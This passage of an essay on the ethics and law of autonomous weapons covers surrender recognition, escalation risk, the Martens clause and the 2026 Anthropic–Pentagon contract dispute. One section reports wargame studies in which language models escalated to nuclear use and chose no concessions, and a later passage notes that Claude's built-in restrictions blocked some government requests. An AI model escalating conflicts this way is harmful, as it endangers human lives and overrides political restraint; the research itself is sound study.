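Suppose one munition hits a tank near the bridge and breaks its track. Its engine is still hot and it still looks like a tank. Three men open the hatches and climb out while a second munition is searching the same area.

The law protects the tank's crew if they are surrendering or badly wounded. It does not protect them if they are running to join other troops, because fleeing soldiers remain lawful targets, unlike airmen who parachute from an aircraft in distress. The second munition cannot respond to these differences, because its target profile describes the tank.

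Sparrow thinks it plausible that software could learn to recognise the tank crew's surrender signal. But the first strike may have jammed the turret or cut its power, leaving the crew unable to give the signal. A successful attack also puts more people out of the fight. If three of the six tanks in the target area are disabled but still hot, the next munition is as likely to hit a disabled tank as a working one.

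A collateral damage estimate may not protect surrendered soldiers either. The treaty wording of the proportionality rule refers to harm to civilians, so three surrendered soldiers beside a tank might add nothing to the estimate.

John Canning, an early contributor to the American debate, proposed that autonomous weapons attack only uncrewed systems, forces that are firing, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. The third option fails in the case of the tank, because a strike on the gun can kill the crew. The second would spare the three men, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever a munition was near, which they may lawfully do.

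Vehicle-only weapons therefore reduce the problem but do not remove it. Planners could reduce it further by making the munition ignore any tank that has already been hit or has open hatches. An operator with a live picture could do more by aborting the attack when a crew surrenders. If the crew raises their hands 12 seconds into a 20-second dive, the operator has eight seconds left to abort.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

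Soldiers have already surrendered to human-operated drones. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal described a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut who gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. Its operators dropped a note with instructions to walk behind the drone, and he followed it to Ukrainian positions. In June 2026 RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported that a Russian drone had helped a trapped Ukrainian soldier reach Russian lines to surrender.

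A larger case followed that autumn. Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in an operation that used armoured carriers full of explosives and robots dropped behind enemy lines (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). *Ukraine-Krieg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) adds that the ground robots were remote-controlled.

Remote operators can also explain what they want. In *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*, Wilkins (2026) describes how soldiers attached a scrap of blanket reading "grandma, sit down" to a ground robot so that a 77-year-old woman would see it as friendly and let it carry her out of Lyman. Wilkins notes that the vast majority of robots on both sides are remote-controlled.

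These cases answer the objection that nobody can surrender to a machine, because a drone can lead someone to captors if there are captors to reach. The cases are not evidence that software can recognise surrender, because in Bakhmut human operators interpreted an improvised gesture, decided to trust it and thought of the note.

In future battles, fewer soldiers may be nearby to take prisoners. In November 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported that Russian drones had defeated an assault by 28 armed ground robots. If the assault had succeeded, the operators would have needed a way to lead prisoners back across the battlefield.

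### Research on recognition

Researchers have proposed ways for machines to recognise people who are hors de combat (out of the fight), but nobody appears to have published error rates for doing this with a weapon's camera. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) rates the recognition of protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly people hors de combat as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its demonstration uses an object detector to find red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. These crosses have a standard shape and a fixed position, so detecting them is weak evidence that a machine can recognise surrendering soldiers.

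*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that weapons detect injuries, medical supplies and a person's condition directly and, if possible, inform the operator. This would shift the burden from the person in danger to the attacker, which is sensible because an unconscious soldier cannot signal. The difficult part is that the weapon must also distinguish such people from soldiers lying in ambush.

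Sparrow discusses an alternative to visual recognition, an electronic beacon that broadcasts surrender on an agreed frequency. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry one, but it is unrealistic to expect every infantry soldier to have one, and even less realistic to expect it of every insurgent. If armies treated the beacon as the only valid signal, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to an autonomous weapon.

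To test recognition software convincingly, testers would film the same soldier in the same place before and after a surrender gesture, and compare wounded people with people lying in wait. They would do both in daylight, darkness and smoke. To be 95% confident that a weapon misses fewer than 1% of surrenders, they would need about 300 independent surrender scenes with no misses. Those scenes would have to resemble real ones, and people on battlefields signal surrender in ways that no test designer has thought of.

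### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It renewed its call for legally binding rules after the Geneva conference in November (ICRC, 2026).

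The possibility of surrender is a good argument for such a ban when nobody supervises the weapon. A tank is a military objective by nature, so a profile of its hull captures most of the reason for attacking it. A profile of a soldier captures much less, because his protection depends on what he is doing and whether he can still fight. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) places the duty to safeguard people hors de combat alongside the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. An army that deploys an unsupervised weapon unable to check whether a soldier is hors de combat has given up verifying the fact about him that is most likely to change.

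The argument is weaker against supervised weapons. An operator who sees a person raise his hands and has time to abort can supply the missing judgement, much as the drone operators did at Bakhmut. A ban that covers these weapons too needs a further reason, such as human dignity.

It would also lose force if machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, compare how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can obey humanitarian law, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends the weapons as a step towards less brutal wars. The comparison is fair, but we still lack measurements of how well machines recognise surrender. Until we have them, it makes sense to keep unsupervised weapons away from people.

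States would still have to decide what counts as targeting a person. Soldiers in Ukraine sometimes attack on motorcycles. A munition programmed to attack motorcycles nominally targets vehicles, but it can hardly destroy one without hitting the rider, who may already be raising his hands to surrender.

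## Political aims and escalation control above the commander

Governments also rule out some lawful attacks to protect their own policy. In November 1950, as Chinese troops crossed the Yalu river into Korea, President Truman's government allowed General Douglas MacArthur to bomb the bridges only at the Korean end. The restriction made the pilots' work harder, but the government accepted this because bombing Chinese territory could have widened the war.

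### How governments steer force

A government's war aims determine how much force is enough. A government that wants only to expel an invader from one province has little reason to strike the invader's capital and good reason to leave the invader a way to stop fighting. Soldiers receive such aims mostly as rules of engagement, target lists and boundaries on a map. A government may put a power station on the no-strike list because it will need the electricity after the war, or ban strikes near a border because the neighbouring country might join the war.

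Leaders also keep some decisions for themselves. During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets in North Vietnam at their Tuesday lunches. Leaders can choose a railway yard in advance because it stays in place, but they can't do the same for a tank that an autonomous weapon finds after launch.

Governments are themselves bound by the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. If the munition in the bridge mission followed a tank into a neutral neighbouring country and destroyed it in an empty field, the strike could satisfy humanitarian law, which governs only how people fight. But the state that launched the munition might have used force unlawfully against its neighbour.

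An automated defence could start a war. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”?* that states could in effect let a machine decide to go to war, for example if autonomous underwater vehicles from two countries clash or software answers a cyberattack by itself. *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024) says states may come to think they need a machine's speed against hypersonic missiles, and urges them to check first whether their own law allows a leader to hand over the decision.

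### The tanks that were leaving

A strike can be lawful, serve the commander's purpose and still ruin a political aim. Suppose the enemy's government offers in secret talks to pull its tanks back from the river for a day as a test of good faith. The commander's government wants the talks to succeed and decides to leave the tanks alone, but the munition has already been in the air for 15 minutes. It finds a tank driving away from the bridge, well clear of the hospital and the border, and destroys it.

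Humanitarian law allows the strike, because soldiers who withdraw have not surrendered. The commander wants no enemy armour near the crossing, and the strike destroys one tank. But the enemy's negotiators leave the talks because they conclude that the talks were a trick to lure their tanks into the open.

The munition stayed within every limit it had been given, but it could not respond to the government's decision, which came after launch. Perhaps ten people knew of that decision, and the commander may not have been among them.

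### How autonomy could escalate a crisis

Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), describes how autonomous weapons could turn a crisis between nuclear powers into a war, or make a war larger. One danger is their speed, which gives a state that fears a sudden attack by them reason to strike first, while it still has the forces to do so. Once fighting starts, the machines may also act faster than ministers can confer. If ministers need 30 minutes and two opposing systems respond to each other every ten seconds, the systems can take 180 actions before the ministers decide.

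Escalation doesn't require full autonomy. In a fictional history by Wiley (2018), the United States and China stumble into a nuclear exchange within two hours. Each believes it is acting in self-defence, and neither uses fully autonomous weapons or intentionally violates the law of armed conflict.

Two machines could also provoke each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) describes Estonian and Russian soldiers patrolling their border, each side with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot reacts at once. A Russian soldier might have seen the man fall and realized the shot was an accident.

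Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side answers. Suppose one side answers with *a* times the force it has just suffered and the other with *b* times. After *n* rounds, the force is multiplied by (*ab*)ⁿ. If both sides answer with 1.2 times the force, it grows about sixfold in five rounds. If one side answers with 1.2 times and the other with 0.7 times, it falls to about 42% of its original level in the same number of rounds.

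In this simple model, restraint by one side can be enough. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, makes a similar case in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). After a tabletop game about a future crisis in the South China Sea, he proposed that the United States and its allies adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refuses. He thinks the Americans would give up little by doing so, because they would probably program their craft that way anyway.

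Accurate, deliberate strikes can cause escalation too. Laird imagines NATO in about 2030 using swarms to destroy Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, to help expel an invasion force from the Baltic region. NATO would see this as an ordinary conventional operation. But Russia might rely on the same networks for its nuclear forces, and might use nuclear weapons while it still could, even if the swarms' software identified every radar correctly.

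Machines may also miss signals of restraint. A government that wants to calm a crisis may fly fewer missions or pull units back. Laird fears that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity would treat this as a chance to attack, as the munition did with the departing tank. A swarm that coordinates its own attacks could make this mistake along a whole front, while a munition with one warhead can make it only once.

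### The officer on submarine B-59

A machine that acts alone also removes the person who might hesitate. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, the heat on board was extreme, and the crew could not tell whether war had begun.

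According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, happened to be on board and helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans dispute how close Savitsky came to firing.

People are not always calmer than machines, since by Orlov's account a person gave the order. The Americans had told Moscow that they would use such charges to call submarines to the surface, but the crews apparently never heard about it. It helped that a second officer had enough authority to object. If an automatic system had been instructed to "fire if attacked", nobody would have been there to object, so the system itself would have had to recognise the charges as harmless.

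### RAND's wargame

RAND simulated this kind of crisis in a wargame and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the game, China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the game move by move.

China followed its AI's advice to blockade one Japanese port with a single destroyer, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare. The first loss was an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and China then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The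 American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act provokes the other side more than intended. The moves suggest that escalation happened at least as much because the Americans could not work out what the AI's blockade meant and because attacking uncrewed craft seemed to carry little risk. Autonomy did not always make matters worse. When the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, China only watched.

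Players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. In a real crisis, this would work only if the other side could tell which setting was in use.

One game with one set of players can reveal a path to war that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how likely that path is or whether the same players would have avoided it with crewed ships and aircraft.

### Language models in simulated crises

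Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis much more often if language models play the leaders or advise them. These experiments are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because a munition that searches for tanks does not choose a national strategy. They are more relevant if a language model directs the weapons or recommends when to launch them.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in a game among eight invented nations. All five showed some escalation, which was hard to predict and in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario.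 *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an existing game with two simple, non-technical changes.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

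GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But each model played only 14 games, counting its game against itself twice. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Instructions may affect escalation more than the choice of model does. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which models played two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe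 their moves freely, so they cannot say which difference mattered. If they are right about goals, a commander who gives a machine the single goal "destroy the enemy's armour" may be creating a risk of escalation.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

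These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because a game involves many decisions. If the decisions were independent, a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would become about 28% over 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games. A large difference remains. Payne's models were in a continuing contest they could win or lose, whereas those in the benchmark made one choice at a time.

The answers were also unstable, which is more worrying if a machine is meant to follow political reasons. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Tracking requires behaviour to change when the reasons change, but here the answers changed even though the situation was the same.

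The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether officials would be steadier. It also left out options such as conditional negotiation. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of their answers about escalation. Models released since then may behave differently.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use open-ended games with language models to inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens next. If it wrongly assumes that a show of force will frighten the enemy, the game will appear to confirm the assumption. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions could capture how odd people are. Human players are also imperfect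 substitutes for leaders, because their decisions in a game don't kill anyone.

### Losses with nobody on board

Uncrewed weapons may also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea, and the United States did not strike back. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew. That crisis also ended without fighting, but both governments had more to lose by giving way.

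RAND's analysis of its wargame supports this argument. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation less likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The safer combination describes a remotely piloted drone better than an autonomous weapon. Neither weapon puts a crew at risk, so the analysis is a good argument for removing the crew but not the operator.

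Lower losses can also tempt governments to use force, though the effects are uncertain. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, sees a possible benefit, because a state could help a victim of aggression when sending soldiers would be too risky. But these weapons would also spare an aggressor's soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect more low-intensity conflicts between equal powers, and any of these conflicts could grow into a larger war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* finds, using a game-theoretic model, that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chances of success, reducing economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting.

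Both sides of this argument can be right. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, but suppose crewed patrols cause two incidents a year, each with a 10% chance of serious escalation, and uncrewed patrols cause ten, each with a 3% chance. Leaders show more restraint after each uncrewed incident, but the expected number of serious escalations rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year.

### Giving a weapon reasons or limits

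Some political aims are easy to turn into limits. In the bridge mission, if the munition checks a vehicle's position again as it starts its 20-second dive, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h can cover only about 220 m before impact, so the 1 km between the box and the border is ample. A government can also let a ship's defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically to protect the crew, but forbid them to attack whoever launched the missiles, so that people decide whether to strike back.

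The Belfer Center expects that if China blockades Taiwan, American policymakers would probably restrict autonomous weapons to tasks such as intelligence collection and laying smart mines, because of the risk of escalation and the opacity of advanced AI. Mines are an odd choice, since a mine that sinks a Chinese warship could escalate the crisis just as a missile could.

Such a weapon does not weigh the political aim. The people and the weapon together can still meet the tracking condition, as long as a change in the government's aim changes the limits before the next strike. This is realistic for a border, which rarely moves, but much harder for a negotiation.

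The government might not want to program a weapon to respect secret talks even if engineers could do it. A munition may come down intact behind enemy lines, and investigators could then read its instructions, as Ukrainian investigators did with the code in a Russian drone. A language model on board could probably interpret "spare tanks that are withdrawing", but a tank that drives away from the bridge may be leaving or looking for a better firing position. Camera images cannot show which, because the explanation is in a conversation between two governments. Someone would have to send the munition this information during the flight, and anyone who can do that can order it to hold fire instead. If the government cannot count on a radio link and wants to be able to accept an offer within ten minutes, it should not launch a munition that searches for 40 minutes.

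## Whether obeying humanitarian law is enough

Suppose the munition in the bridge mission never made an unlawful strike. It would spare the armoured ambulance and any tank crew that surrendered, and it would hold fire whenever the danger to the family in the farmhouse was excessive. It could still wreck secret peace talks by destroying a tank that was leaving, because humanitarian law does not protect a government's diplomacy. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a munition could also do something morally wrong, and so would need to respond to moral reasons beyond the law.

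### The case for stopping at the law

Humanitarian law is public, states have agreed to most of it, and courts can use it to judge an attack. Moral views vary from person to person. If manufacturers built their own moral views into their weapons, each could use a different standard that no parliament had chosen and a court could not apply.

The law also already takes morality into account. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams and said the ban marked the point where the necessities of war should yield to humanity. Later treaties made similar compromises. An army cannot use military necessity as an excuse for breaking a rule, because the states that wrote the rule already allowed for necessity. By the same reasoning, someone who appeals to humanity to forbid what the rule permits is counting again a consideration that those states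 already included.

Most importantly, the rules of humanitarian law are the same for both sides, so enemies can agree to spare each other's prisoners even though they rarely agree on who is right. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people respond better to the reasons that apply to them by following its orders than by judging each case themselves. Humanitarian law plausibly meets this condition for a frightened gunner with ten seconds to decide, and perhaps for a munition too.

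These are good reasons to treat the law as a minimum for every weapon, but weaker reasons to go no further. States could agree on the rules partly because they left out what they disagreed about. The drafters of the 1977 rules weighed humanity against necessity without considering machines that select targets, so raising humanity again for these machines may not be counting it twice. And a commander with time and good advisers may make better decisions than a frightened gunner by considering more than whether the law permits an attack.

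### Lawful attacks that achieve nothing

A munition that never fired would comply with every prohibition on attacks, so the reason to fire has to come from someone's purpose. A strike can still be lawful when that purpose no longer exists.

At about five in the morning on 11 November 1918, delegates signed the armistice that ended the fighting on the Western Front at eleven. The laws of war did not forbid attacks in the six hours between, and some commanders attacked even though they knew of the armistice. An American division took the town of Stenay that morning, partly because its general had heard that his men could bathe there, and suffered more than 300 casualties.

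Other leaders have stopped attacks they could probably have continued lawfully. In February 1991 American aircraft bombed columns of Iraqi vehicles retreating from Kuwait. Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, later wrote that the television pictures had begun to suggest slaughter for its own sake. That worry was one reason President George H. W. Bush ended the fighting on 28 February.

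Defenders of the law can reply that it leaves room for such restraint, and that commanders can order it through rules of engagement. The munition would then obey both the law and its orders, and would stop when a commander told it to. This is a good way to design a weapon, but defenders who propose it concede that the law alone is not enough. A munition that treated every lawful target as worth destroying would have kept attacking until eleven, because the orders reflect reasons that the law does not contain.

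### Soldiers who fight for an unjust cause

Humanitarian law gives invading soldiers the same right to kill as defending soldiers. Michael Walzer defended this equality in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that soldiers on both sides threaten one another and that few of them chose the war.

Revisionist just-war theory denies that obeying humanitarian law is enough to make killing in war permissible. Jeff McMahan, its best-known defender, argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that people lose their right not to be killed only if they are responsible for a wrongful threat. A guard who draws a gun on a bank robber does not give the robber a right to shoot in self-defence. Likewise, people who defend their country against an unjust invasion do not lose their right not to be killed.

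If McMahan is right and the army in the bridge mission is an unjust invader, nearly every strike on a defending tank is wrong, even if the munition follows the law perfectly. The commander's proportionality judgement also fails, because the commander weighs the danger to the family in the farmhouse against the military advantage of getting a brigade across the river. In an unjust invasion, a successful crossing is a further harm and cannot justify risking anyone's life.

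McMahan does not want to put this view into the law of war. Almost every government says its war is just, so a law that let only the just side kill would in practice let both sides kill. Soldiers who were already criminals for fighting would also have less reason to spare prisoners. A munition designed to fire only for a just cause would raise the same problem, because it would have to rely on its owner's opinion of the cause and so would fire in almost every war.

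It therefore makes sense to leave the justice of the war out of the munition's settings. The people who build and launch the munition still have to consider whether the war is just, because the munition can't.

### Dignity and who decides

Some critics would object to an autonomous strike even if it were lawful and served a just cause, because no human decided to kill that particular person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report that machines "lack morality and mortality". He argued that a person should make any decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost.

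The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), fourteen scholars who filed a brief in an American court case, reach a similar conclusion from the traditional conditions for fighting justly. They hold that someone must judge, for each violent act, whether the force is proportionate and whether it spares noncombatants. Such judgements require practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern matching". They conclude that lethal autonomous weapons could never meet the conditions. They add that Catholic tradition does not regard every legal use of a tool as appropriate.

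The word "never" is too strong. The argument, like Asaro's demand for a considered decision in every case, is weaker when the munition searches a small area that an officer has studied beforehand.

The most serious reply to the dignity objection is that more civilians could die if humans made the decisions. Suppose human gunners would mistakenly kill ten civilians in a campaign, while the perfectly lawful munition would kill four, all in strikes where the harm was not excessive. The six people it would save also have dignity, and someone who still prefers the gunners must explain to their families why it mattered more that a person made the decision.

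Armed forces can often avoid this choice by having a person supervise the munition. If supervision would lead to no additional deaths, dignity is a good enough reason to require it. If it would lead to many, for example because a missile will hit a crowded ship in eight seconds, preventing those deaths should take priority over the objection.

### The Martens clause

Humanitarian law refers to standards outside its written rules. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed a clause to cover whatever the treaty left out. Its modern version, Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

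Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. The narrowest reading is that it only confirms that customary law still applies where a treaty has no rule. Under the broadest, a weapon can be unlawful solely because it conflicts with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause in 2018 to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

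International courts have read the clause cautiously. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not conclude that it banned nuclear weapons in every circumstance. In 2000 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia declined to treat humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law, but used them to interpret imprecise rules. If the clause only guides interpretation, it could not ban autonomous weapons. It could still support the ICRC's view that people must make the legal judgement themselves, because the text of Article 57 is open to dispute on that point.

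Public conscience is also hard to measure. In a 2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Horowitz found in a 2016 study that Americans' opposition depended on the circumstances, with support rising if other countries were developing such weapons. Majorities can also approve of cruelty, and a survey answer given in a minute is weak evidence of considered moral judgement.

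The clause complicates both sides of the argument. Because it is part of humanitarian law, a munition that followed only the written rules would not be following the whole law. To follow the whole law, it would also have to respond to principles that nobody has reduced to settings, and the law would then lose some of the clarity that made it attractive as a standard.

### Human rights law

The perfectly lawful munition could also violate human rights law, under which the police may generally kill only as a last resort, to protect someone from a serious threat, and must try to arrest suspects if they can. Humanitarian law, by contrast, lets an army attack enemy soldiers while they sleep.

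Suppose the war ends and the government keeps the munition to guard the bridge. Smugglers approach in an old troop carrier. Humanitarian law no longer gives anyone the right to attack the vehicle, and the police would have to try to stop it. A munition that still followed the rules for attacks in war would kill people who should have been arrested.

Human rights law and humanitarian law conflict less during a war. The International Court of Justice stated in its 1996 opinion that the right to life continues in wartime, but that humanitarian law determines whether a killing in combat is arbitrary. This answer works well for ordinary battles but less well in occupied territory, where soldiers do police work. The United States also denies that the main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds it abroad.

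The UN committee that oversees the covenant added an exception in 2018. In its view, a state that commits aggression violates the right to life of the people its aggression kills. This conclusion resembles McMahan's, but the committee holds the state responsible rather than each soldier.

### Reasons people have in mind and reasons that count

The general's reason for attacking Stenay was that he wanted baths for his men and believed the town had them. Philosophers call this a motivating reason, a combination of belief and desire that leads someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The approaching end of the war was a normative reason not to attack.

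A commander's intent can conflict with the better reasons when the commander has the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a school for a barracks, or knows the facts but misjudges their importance. Even if the commander wants only what the law allows and a munition carries out that wish exactly, the better reasons may be against the strike.

The tracking condition must concern normative reasons to keep its link with moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea from a theory on which a drug addict with an irresistible craving lacks control because he cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. He still acts on a motivating reason, since he wants the drug and believes a dose will satisfy him. A munition that responded only to its commander's wishes could likewise fail to respond to good reasons.

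Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe their scale mostly in terms of intentions, plans and norms. Both kinds of reason can occur at every level. For example, an operator can be wrong about a vehicle, and a government can be wrong about a war.

Normative reasons make it harder to use tracking to assign responsibility. If children's deaths would be bad, the operator, the commander and the engineer all have the same reason to prevent them. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total happiness they produce, think all moral reasons are shared in this way. Investigators who learn that the munition responded to such a reason still do not know which of the three controlled it. They would have to rely on the tracing condition and ask who understood the munition and accepted responsibility for it.

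Acting on normative reasons can also conflict with human control. If the munition refused an order that was wrong but that everyone in the chain of command believed was right, it would be following normative reasons, yet no person would have decided that it should hold fire. In practice, engineers can program only what somebody believes is a good reason. But they can make mistakes easier to correct, so that a person who discovers a better reason can change what the munition does before its next strike.

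### The contract dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the US government and an AI company fought over whether a supplier may set limits stricter than the law. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Pentagon, ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. It wanted models without usage rules that might limit lawful military applications.

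Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had been negotiating over such language since autumn 2025. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. In a memo, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain it "beyond what is in the law".

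Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons restriction was about reliability, so the dispute is a less direct test of whether the law is enough than that phrase suggests. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave the same reason a day later. Much of this objection would not apply to the perfectly lawful munition. The Catholic scholars supported Anthropic in court but noted that their own position was stricter, because they oppose such weapons on principle.

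On surveillance, Amodei did argue that the law is not enough. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers did not foresee. A similar argument is possible for weapons, but Amodei does not make it in his statement.

Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises the question of why a contract for "any lawful purpose" would need an exception for autonomous weapons. Using them under current conditions would probably violate international law, so the contract arguably excludes it already. One possible answer is that the parties may disagree about what is lawful. Under the general clause, the Pentagon can act on its own lawyers' reading unless a court overrules them, while a named exception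 applies whichever reading is correct.

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and that a commander in the middle of an operation should not need a supplier's permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the second point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department call them in real time to request an exception. If they did, it was reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about needing permission.

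But a company can refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe without claiming the right to make military decisions. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes those decisions, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The courts have not settled whether the law is a sufficient moral limit, because no party asked them to decide that question. On 27 August the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different statute. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds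 Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing.

The contract terms could affect a weapon's behaviour only if people in the Pentagon honoured them. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could neither enforce its usage policy by technical means nor see how the Pentagon used its models. The appeals court pointed instead to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Such restrictions change a system's behaviour directly, which makes them a more effective safeguard than contract terms but also a greater worry for a commander.

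Under a contract for "any lawful use", the Pentagon's commanders can still follow rules stricter than the law, so the phrase does not commit the Pentagon to the view that only the law matters. It does remove the supplier's reasons for limiting use, and leaves those of the government and its officers. If the government later loosened its policy on autonomous weapons, the contract would allow whatever the new policy and the law allowed, while a contract with a named exception would still forbid the excepted use.

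## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza at each level of command

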